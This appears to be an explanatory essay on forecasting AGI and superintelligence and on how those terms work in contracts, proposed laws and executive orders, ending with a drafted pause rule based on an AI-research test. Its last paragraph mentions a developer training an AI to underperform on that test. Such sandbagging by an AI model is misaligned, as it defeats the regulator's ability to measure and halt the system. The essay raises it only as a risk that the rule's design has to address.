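In the previous year's survey, the forecasts were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. A year of rapid progress in AI moved the forecast for tasks by 13 years, while asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69. AI Impacts found that the form of the question had a smaller effect. Researchers who were given years and asked for probabilities gave later dates than those who were given probabilities and asked for years.

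The answer options can also affect the result. *A major flaw*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a LEAP question that described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 but had no "none of these" option. Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described would have had to choose it anyway, and readers couldn't distinguish that person from someone who thought the scenario was exactly right.

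A survey that uses the same wording each time can still show whether researchers' forecasts are moving earlier or later, even if the dates deserve little trust.

### Scenarios and extrapolations

A scenario describes one way events might unfold, and its dates need not be anyone's best guess. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, describes in detail how AI companies fully automate coding and then reach superintelligence within 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. They wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. But each added detail makes a scenario less likely to happen exactly as written, even if it also makes it more useful to debate.

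A detailed scenario is useful because people can check it as time passes. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's twelve months from full coding automation to superintelligence would become about eighteen, starting in late 2027 and ending in mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to 75%, which would shorten the period to sixteen months.

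For the Automated Coder, the August report prefers a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 2 means that they work twice as fast as they would without AI. The method assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals, so that:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((*T* − 1) / (*N* − 1))

Here *N* is the current speed-up and *T* is the speed-up at which the Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for *N*, 20 for *T* and five months for the doubling time, which gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months from August 2026.

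| Speed-up now | Doubling time | Months remaining | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | Late 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The inputs in the second and third rows also come from the report. The shorter doubling time follows from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The 1.04 is the low end of the range in a METR study, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. Even with the same method and target, the choice between these imperfect measurements moves the date by more than two years.

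The group's full model combines this method with two others, which extrapolate time horizons and company revenue. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three gave nearly the same date. Their agreement justifies more confidence only to the extent that the methods are independent. The same person guessed the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that he and his colleagues might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The model gave Halstead a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030, but he lowered it to 60% to allow for unnoticed mistakes.

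### Four pathways from AGI to ASI

A forecast date for AGI doesn't imply a date for ASI. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI, which could run in parallel.

The most straightforward approach is **scaling**, in which developers use more computing power to train larger models and run them for longer on each problem. Developers could run short of money, electricity or good training data, although AI systems may be able to produce more data by practising in simulations and in the real world. Even without a shortage, each improvement might require more computing power than the last. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the one before, computing power that grows tenfold a year yields only one step a year.

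A **paradigm shift** would replace today's methods with better ones. This pathway matters most if current methods reach their natural limits, which Genewein and colleagues think could happen by the end of the decade. It is also the hardest to forecast, because forecasters can extrapolate a trend in computing power but have no reliable trend for future discoveries.

ASI could also emerge from a large collective of AGIs. Such a collective would be easier to assemble than a human one, since a developer can copy an experienced AI together with everything it has learned. But copies share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may all miss the same error. Some work also can't be divided among them.

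The fourth pathway is **recursive self-improvement**, in which AI builds better AI, as Good described. It could speed up the other three, because an AI doing research might find a better way to train models, a new paradigm or a better way for AIs to cooperate.

The forecast for the collective pathway is the simplest to calculate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these increase what they call "effective compute" 11.25-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. At that rate, a company that can run 1,000 copies of an AGI today could run 100 million in five years.

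The result depends on all three trends continuing.

| What keeps growing | Yearly growth | Copies after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 10-fold | 100 million |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4-fold | About 1 million |
| Hardware only | 1.5-fold | About 7,600 |

It also assumes that the company runs the same AI throughout and spends the extra computing power on making copies of it. If customers want a smarter model that takes 100 times as much computing power to run, the 100 million copies become 1 million. A developer may also prefer to use its computers for research.

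Whether 100 million copies of an AI would count as an ASI depends on the kind of problem. If each copy has the abilities of a median person, together they may be no better at original physics than 100 million median people.

### Diminishing returns and the speed of self-improvement

Self-improvement speeds up research, while research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. Genewein and colleagues describe these as competing effects, where small differences can greatly change the outcome. If the amount of research doubles every year and the difficulty of the next discovery grows 1.8-fold, discoveries come nearly three times as fast after ten years. If difficulty grows 2.2-fold instead, they come at about two-fifths of the original rate. Nobody can yet measure either effect precisely enough to tell which outcome to expect.

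*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, sets out the mathematics. It starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the growth of technology:

rate of improvement = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

- *A* is the level of technology, in this case how efficiently an AI uses computing power.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
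- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.8, they make progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

If AIs do the research, making them more efficient also lets the company run more of them. Research labour *L* is then the available computing power multiplied by *A*. Substituting this into the equation gives *A* a total exponent of 1 + λ − β. If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, growth speeds up until the curve becomes vertical. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

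The effect on the time from AGI to ASI can be very large. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after AGI takes six months, λ is 0.8, computing power is fixed, and ASI arrives after ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement. Each doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

| β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% shorter | 2 years 4 months |
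| 0.8 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.0 | 15% longer | 10 years |

A ten-year gap therefore only requires the difficulty of finding new ideas to rise somewhat faster than in the five-year case. It is possible even if progress continues and AI systems take over AI research.

In the first row, the doublings get so short that infinitely many would fit into 32 months. Hardly anyone expects that to happen, and the Forethought paper argues that it is less likely than the equation suggests. The curve can become vertical only if the time from one AI to its improved successor, which the paper calls the generation time, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each doubling needs a newly trained model and training takes at least three months, the interval in the first row lengthens from 28 months to 36. The next ten doublings would then take another 30 months instead of less than four. The AI Futures Project made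 a similar correction in August by including the training a model needs before it can benefit from new software, and very fast takeoffs became less likely.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming vertical, for example if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. This is a narrow possibility in the paper's simple model, but a limited generation time makes it much more plausible. The difference may not matter in practice to someone preparing for ASI, since growth soon becomes too fast to react to in both cases.

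The more serious limitation is that *A* measures only efficiency. An AI that becomes a thousand times more efficient can do a thousand times as much work of the same quality, which the paper calls a "labour explosion". AIs could also use their research to become more intelligent, so the paper treats the model as something of a lower bound. The table assumes ten doublings, but nobody knows how many an ASI would need.

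### The speed-up at Anthropic

Until late 2026, most of the evidence about self-improvement came from the AI companies themselves. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after almost three months with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

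Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model let them work up to twelve times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. Even if the estimates were accurate, the company might not be advancing twelve times as fast, because one person's extra output may have to wait for someone else's decision or for a free computer.

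There are good reasons to be cautious about METR's own figure too. It is based on an index of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look faster by comparison. METR saw no major bottleneck to progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident in this conclusion. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

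The report nevertheless changed some forecasts a great deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. This milestone means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching this milestone before 2029 at 50%.

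Most of their simpler calculations also give dates in the second half of 2027, and one gives mid-2028. This agreement adds less support than it seems to, because most of these calculations extend recent trends at one company. The group published the post quickly and admits it may contain modelling errors. Still, the forecasters had publicly committed to a model, and they changed their dates within a week of the evidence that contradicted it.

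With a constant twofold speed-up, a step from AGI to ASI that would have taken ten years would take five. An intelligence explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing, from 2 to 4 to 8 and so on, and one measurement isn't enough to tell whether it will.

### How definitions change the interval

Even with perfect foresight, forecasters would give different intervals if they used different definitions. Suppose everyone knew that AI would pass four levels on the following dates:

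- In 2030, it matches the median person at most cognitive tasks.
- In 2032, it beats 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation.
- In 2033, it beats the best individuals at virtually everything.
- In 2038, it beats large groups of experts at virtually everything.

| AGI begins at | ASI means beating the best individuals (2033) | ASI means beating large groups of experts (2038) |
|---|---|---|
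| The median person (2030) | 3 years | 8 years |
| The 90th percentile of professionals (2032) | 1 year | 6 years |
| The best individuals (2033) | None | 5 years |

The case in the last row occurs in practice. In some of its charts, the AI Futures Project uses "AGI" for what it otherwise calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system would be close to superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. The group gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. A reader who took that as a forecast of AI with median human ability would badly misunderstand it.

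The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI counts only systems that are for sale, but a developer can use models internally without releasing them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the acceleration came from internal models that Anthropic had not released. Under a straight-shot strategy like SSI's, AGI by the institute's definition could therefore arrive after ASI.

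The time between AGI and its economic effects requires a separate forecast. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance by 2027 of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In its central scenario, which had a 50% chance, AI would be doing half of knowledge jobs within ten years of reaching that level. Most of that change could come late in the ten years, so a reader was wrong to conclude from the forecast that the writer should be willing to bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028.

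Subtracting one median from another is also a poor way to estimate the interval. Suppose three forecasters give these dates:

| Forecaster | AGI | ASI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2060 | 30 years |
| B | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
| C | 2050 | 2052 | 2 years |
| Median | 2040 | 2052 | 2 years |

The median dates are 12 years apart, but the median interval is two years, and none of the three forecasters expects an interval close to 12 years. A survey should therefore include a direct question about the interval.

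Halstead's August forecast considers a range of lengths for a similar interval, from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. He capped each simulated takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip production. In a quarter of cases he also set a minimum of six months, in case some steps must happen in sequence in ways the model doesn't represent. The particular numbers are guesses, but a range from months to more than ten years fairly reflects how little anyone knows about λ and β.

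### A forecast question for each stage

A good question about AGI fixes the test before anyone knows which systems will take it:

> Will one AI system match the median person who does the work for a living on at least 450 of 500 non-physical tasks by 31 December 2035?

Before forecasting begins, a named organisation would choose the 500 tasks at random from an official list of occupations and keep the test materials secret. Some tasks should last a month, so that learning on the job matters. The AI would get the same tools as the people and no human help. It would have to succeed in nine out of ten attempts, at no more than five times the human cost. Experts would mark the work without knowing who had done it. If nobody had run the test by the deadline, the answer would be no.

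The sample is large enough to limit the role of luck. A system that could do 87% of all such tasks would have about a 3% chance of reaching 450, and one that could do 93% would pass more than 99% of the time. People who prefer a different definition of AGI could ask a second question that changes the 450 or the word "median". The difference between the two forecasts would show how much the definition affects the forecast.

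ASI is harder because no group of 10,000 experts will spend ten years providing a comparison. Past progress can serve as a substitute:

> By 31 December 2045, will one AI system take a year or less to improve the state of the art in at least 18 of 20 fields by more than people did between 2000 and 2010?

Each field needs a clear measure, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram or the accuracy of a weather forecast a week ahead. The one-year limit should apply only to the AI's own work, since a drug trial or a durability test may take much longer. The comparison is imperfect because improving a battery may be harder now than in 2000, and 20 fields can't represent everything people do. An ASI would also fail if nobody had asked it to work on these problems. But the requirement for a single system rules out a collection of narrow programs, and it would be very hard to argue that a system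 that passed was only human-level.

People can't ask a comparable question about convergence until they agree on which event the word refers to, because each meaning calls for a different question. Even if they agreed on a merger of people and machines, the forecast date would depend on the threshold they chose. For example, the question of whether 1% of adults in a named country will have a brain implant connected to an AI by 2045 would have a clear answer, but a yes would show only that many people had implants.

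## Using the terms in public debate, contracts and policy

"AGI" and "superintelligence" now appear in commercial agreements, campaign statements and government orders, and some of these documents define the terms much more carefully than others. Bad wording in a forecast question leads to arguments about who was right, but in a contract or law it can lead to disputes over who owes billions of dollars or whether somebody has committed a crime.

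### The AGI clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that Microsoft would become its preferred partner for selling some of its "pre-AGI technologies". But Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, as Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's only public definition of AGI was in its charter, and the phrase "most economically valuable work" is too vague for two companies to determine when a licence has ended.

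A 2023 agreement was more definite. According to investor documents that the news site The Information described, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. These profits totaled about $100 billion. The definition is strange as a description of intelligence but makes some sense as a contract term, because it prevented OpenAI from cutting off its investors before its technology could repay them. It still left room for dispute because the systems only had to be capable of generating the profits, so OpenAI might have relied on a forecast.

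Who could declare AGI mattered as much as how it was defined, because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could make that declaration, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced that month, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Verification would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would have lasted until verification or the end of 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. The announcement doesn't define AGI or explain who would choose the panel.

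A lot of money would have depended on when the panel verified AGI. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, a figure neither company has confirmed. At that rate, if OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year, each year's delay would have been worth $10 billion to Microsoft.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement again on 27 April 2026, and both published the changes. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

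OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison infers from its wording about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the clause is gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel or a duty to announce AGI. In late October, Infobae still described the April terms as current.

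| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Only the charter's definition was public | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, revenue share and some research rights |
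| April 2026 | No test announced | Nobody | Nothing announced |

Fixed dates are much easier to apply than the old clause, but the old clause would have kept AGI out of an ordinary commercial licence. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft can now use it for at least four years.

### Calls to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports its development.

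The statement's preamble defines superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This specifies which abilities to compare and with whom, but "all humans" could mean each person individually or everyone working together. AI might outperform every individual years before it outperforms everyone working together.

The statement sets no test for superintelligence and doesn't say who would judge whether a system qualifies. It also prohibits development, so work would have to stop before a superintelligent system exists. The prohibition can't depend on what companies call their products, because Meta already uses "superintelligence" for a personal assistant and another company could try to build ASI under a different name. Somebody would have to decide which research projects lead to superintelligence.

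This vagueness is acceptable in a campaign and may even help, because people who disagree about the exact threshold can still sign if they agree that AI far beyond it would be dangerous. A law needs more detail, especially if people can be imprisoned for breaking it.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law banning superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which would last until the government had a working system for reviewing safety. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, so the ban needs a precise definition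 of superintelligence even more than the campaign statement does.

The pause avoids this problem because engineers can count operations. But the count measures how much computing went into a model, and the capability that a given amount of computing produces changes over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers could match today's 10²⁵-operation model in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the limit. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the limit or accept that it covers less and less.

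### An order that calls all AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the new name as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. A White House fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, explains the change by saying that "artificial intelligence" implies technology that simply imitates or automates human intelligence.

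Donald Trump's order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the full text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that this law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. A program that forecasts how many loaves a bakery will sell on Saturday would therefore be "Super Intelligence" in a federal report, although it is narrow AI in the usual sequence of stages.

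A reader has to check who wrote a document and when. If an agency reports in 2027 that 20% of small firms use superintelligence, the agency may only mean that these firms use chatbots and forecasting software.

The definition may not last, because the order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new one that reflects the abilities of "today's frontier systems". If the proposal covers only those systems, agencies will have no approved word for the loaf forecaster, since the order also tells them not to acknowledge the term "AI". If it covers every system, the word will not show how capable a system is.

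For now, the order has little legal effect outside government. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order changes no statute and imposes no duties on private companies. Only Congress can change the legal definition of AI, and doing so could change which products existing AI laws cover.

Trump said in November that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and that companies might challenge it as compelled speech. The rule could also confuse investors. A bakery chain that told shareholders it was "investing in super intelligence" might comply with the rule and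 still mislead some of them about its plans.

### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord as a one-page voluntary agreement. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

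The companies agree to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, these commitments apply to companies that develop and deploy *frontier* models, the most advanced ones. Neither article reports a definition of superintelligence in the accord. If there is none, that would have little effect on these four commitments, since none of them starts or stops when a model becomes superintelligent.

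The larger gap is in testing. The accord sets no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies will meet to develop standards. Two companies with similar models could hire different auditors and get opposite results, both in good faith. The accord may still have some legal influence. Arnold & Porter expect that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that didn't sign.

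The United States and China use different names for their new AI talks. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune. The two names mean the same thing if the American one uses the term as Trump's order does, but not if "superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability.

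Without an agreed definition, the two governments could disagree about what belongs in the talks. If an AI agent from one country hacked a bank in the other, the governments would need to discuss it quickly, even though the agent might be much less capable than a superintelligence. The broad Chinese name clearly covers such an incident, but a narrow reading of the American name would exclude it.

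### People who expect different stages

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, uses the metaphor of three "pills" to sort people by the stage of AI they expect. This distinction helps explain why some policy arguments are never resolved.

Three officials might all say that their country must "prepare for advanced AI" but expect different things. The first expects useful software that people will keep supervising. She wants better training for civil servants and thinks talk of extinction is absurd. The second expects AGI and wants to know how the tax system will work if companies stop hiring bookkeepers. The third expects ASI soon after AGI and thinks a five-year plan for retraining bookkeepers is futile given the scale of the change.

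The officials mostly disagree about a forecast, though each may think the others are careless or hysterical. The first official would probably stop defending her training scheme as a complete plan if the third persuaded her that ASI was likely by 2035. The third might lose interest in an international treaty if she persuaded him that AI would level off below human ability.

People who disagree about AGI or superintelligence could find out where they differ by asking each other what they expect AI to be able to do in 2035, and how likely they think it is. Two people who both give superintelligence a 10% chance can still disagree about how much a government should spend on a 10% risk, but they will know that their disagreement is about spending.

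### Dropping the words or keeping them

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no threshold of ability will produce sudden effects. A company's declaration that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments no particular reason to act, since what matters is how people use the technology.

Under the OpenAI–Microsoft clause, a verified declaration of AGI would have cost Microsoft a share of OpenAI's revenue. The contract itself would have caused that loss, so the clause is only an apparent counterexample to the argument, and the companies have since removed it. The argument works well for effects that depend on adoption. It is weaker for AI research inside an AI company, which can start using a new model long before any customer does. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic came from this kind of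 internal use.

In *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a goal for researchers. They describe six traps. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people believe they share a goal because they use the same word for it. Another is "generality debt", in which researchers put off deciding what "general" should mean. They recommend more specific goals, several approaches at once, and a bigger role for other disciplines and communities.

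For a research project, a specific goal such as "build an AI that helps small bakeries reduce waste" is better than "build AGI", because the team can tell whether it is succeeding. The term "AGI" is still useful in public debate. Companies are trying to build systems that do almost any mental work, and people who want to discuss or oppose those plans need a name for them.

The terms are worth keeping mainly because they mark large differences in consequences. AI that can do a bookkeeper's job raises questions about wages, tax and education, while AI that can out-plan every government raises the question of whether people could still control it. A minister who reads only the first line of a briefing should be able to tell which kind of AI it concerns, even if experts disagree about the boundary between them.

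Replacing terms such as "AGI" may not help much. "Transformative AI" avoids arguments about human-level ability but leads to new ones about which changes are as big as the Industrial Revolution. Narrower terms such as "Automated Coder" are clearer because they describe much less, so they are too limited for discussing the whole future of AI.

Many legal rules are effective despite vague wording. Drivers must take "reasonable care", for example, and courts have established what this means over thousands of accidents. This works because people learn from each case before the next one. A court might never hear a second case about superintelligence, so the people drafting the rule have to settle more of its meaning in advance.

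The stage words are worth keeping in headlines and conversation, where people can use them to indicate roughly what kind of AI they mean. Contract or legal clauses that impose duties should not depend on them. The American order makes "superintelligence" less useful even as shorthand, because the word now covers both ASI and loaf forecasts.

### How to replace a vague threshold

Consider a rule that says, "A developer must pause training when its AI becomes superintelligent." A drafter can make it usable by naming four things:

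1. **The ability.** This depends on what the rule is for. Suppose its purpose is to prevent AI from improving itself faster than people can check the results. The relevant ability is then AI research, and skill at poetry doesn't matter.
2. **The comparator.** The rule needs a reference human. An experienced AI researcher is a sensible choice if the pause should come early. A whole laboratory would set a much higher bar.
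3. **The test.** It should use new problems, give both sides the same resources and state the pass mark.
4. **The judge.** Neither the developer nor its competitors should decide, because both have money at stake.

The rule could then read:

> Every three months, an evaluator appointed by the regulator will give a developer's AI 30 unpublished problems in AI research. Thirty experienced researchers will each attempt a different one. The AI and the researcher will have one week and the same computing budget for each problem. If the AI, without human help, produces the better result on at least 20 problems, the developer must stop training more capable models within 24 hours. A developer that refuses the test must also stop.

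This is much longer, but people who disagree about whether a system is superintelligent could still agree on whether the developer has to stop. They could also argue usefully about the details. For example, someone who thinks the threshold is too low could propose 25 problems or a team of ten researchers.

An AI could still reach the pass mark by luck. One exactly as good as the researchers, with an even chance on each problem, would reach 20 about 5% of the time. Over four tests a year, it would have an 18% chance of triggering the pause at least once. If the rule required a second test with new problems before the pause took effect, that yearly chance would fall to about 1%. An AI that won 80% of the problems on average would still pass both tests, and trigger the pause, about 95% of the time.

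The new rule also covers less than the old one seemed to. It would apply to a specialised research AI that couldn't do most other jobs, which is useful if such a system could start an intelligence explosion. But a government that also worried about engineered viruses would need a second rule, because the first wouldn't cover an AI that was extremely good at designing dangerous viruses but mediocre at research. A developer could also train its AI to do badly on the test, so the evaluator would need access to the training records as well as the results.
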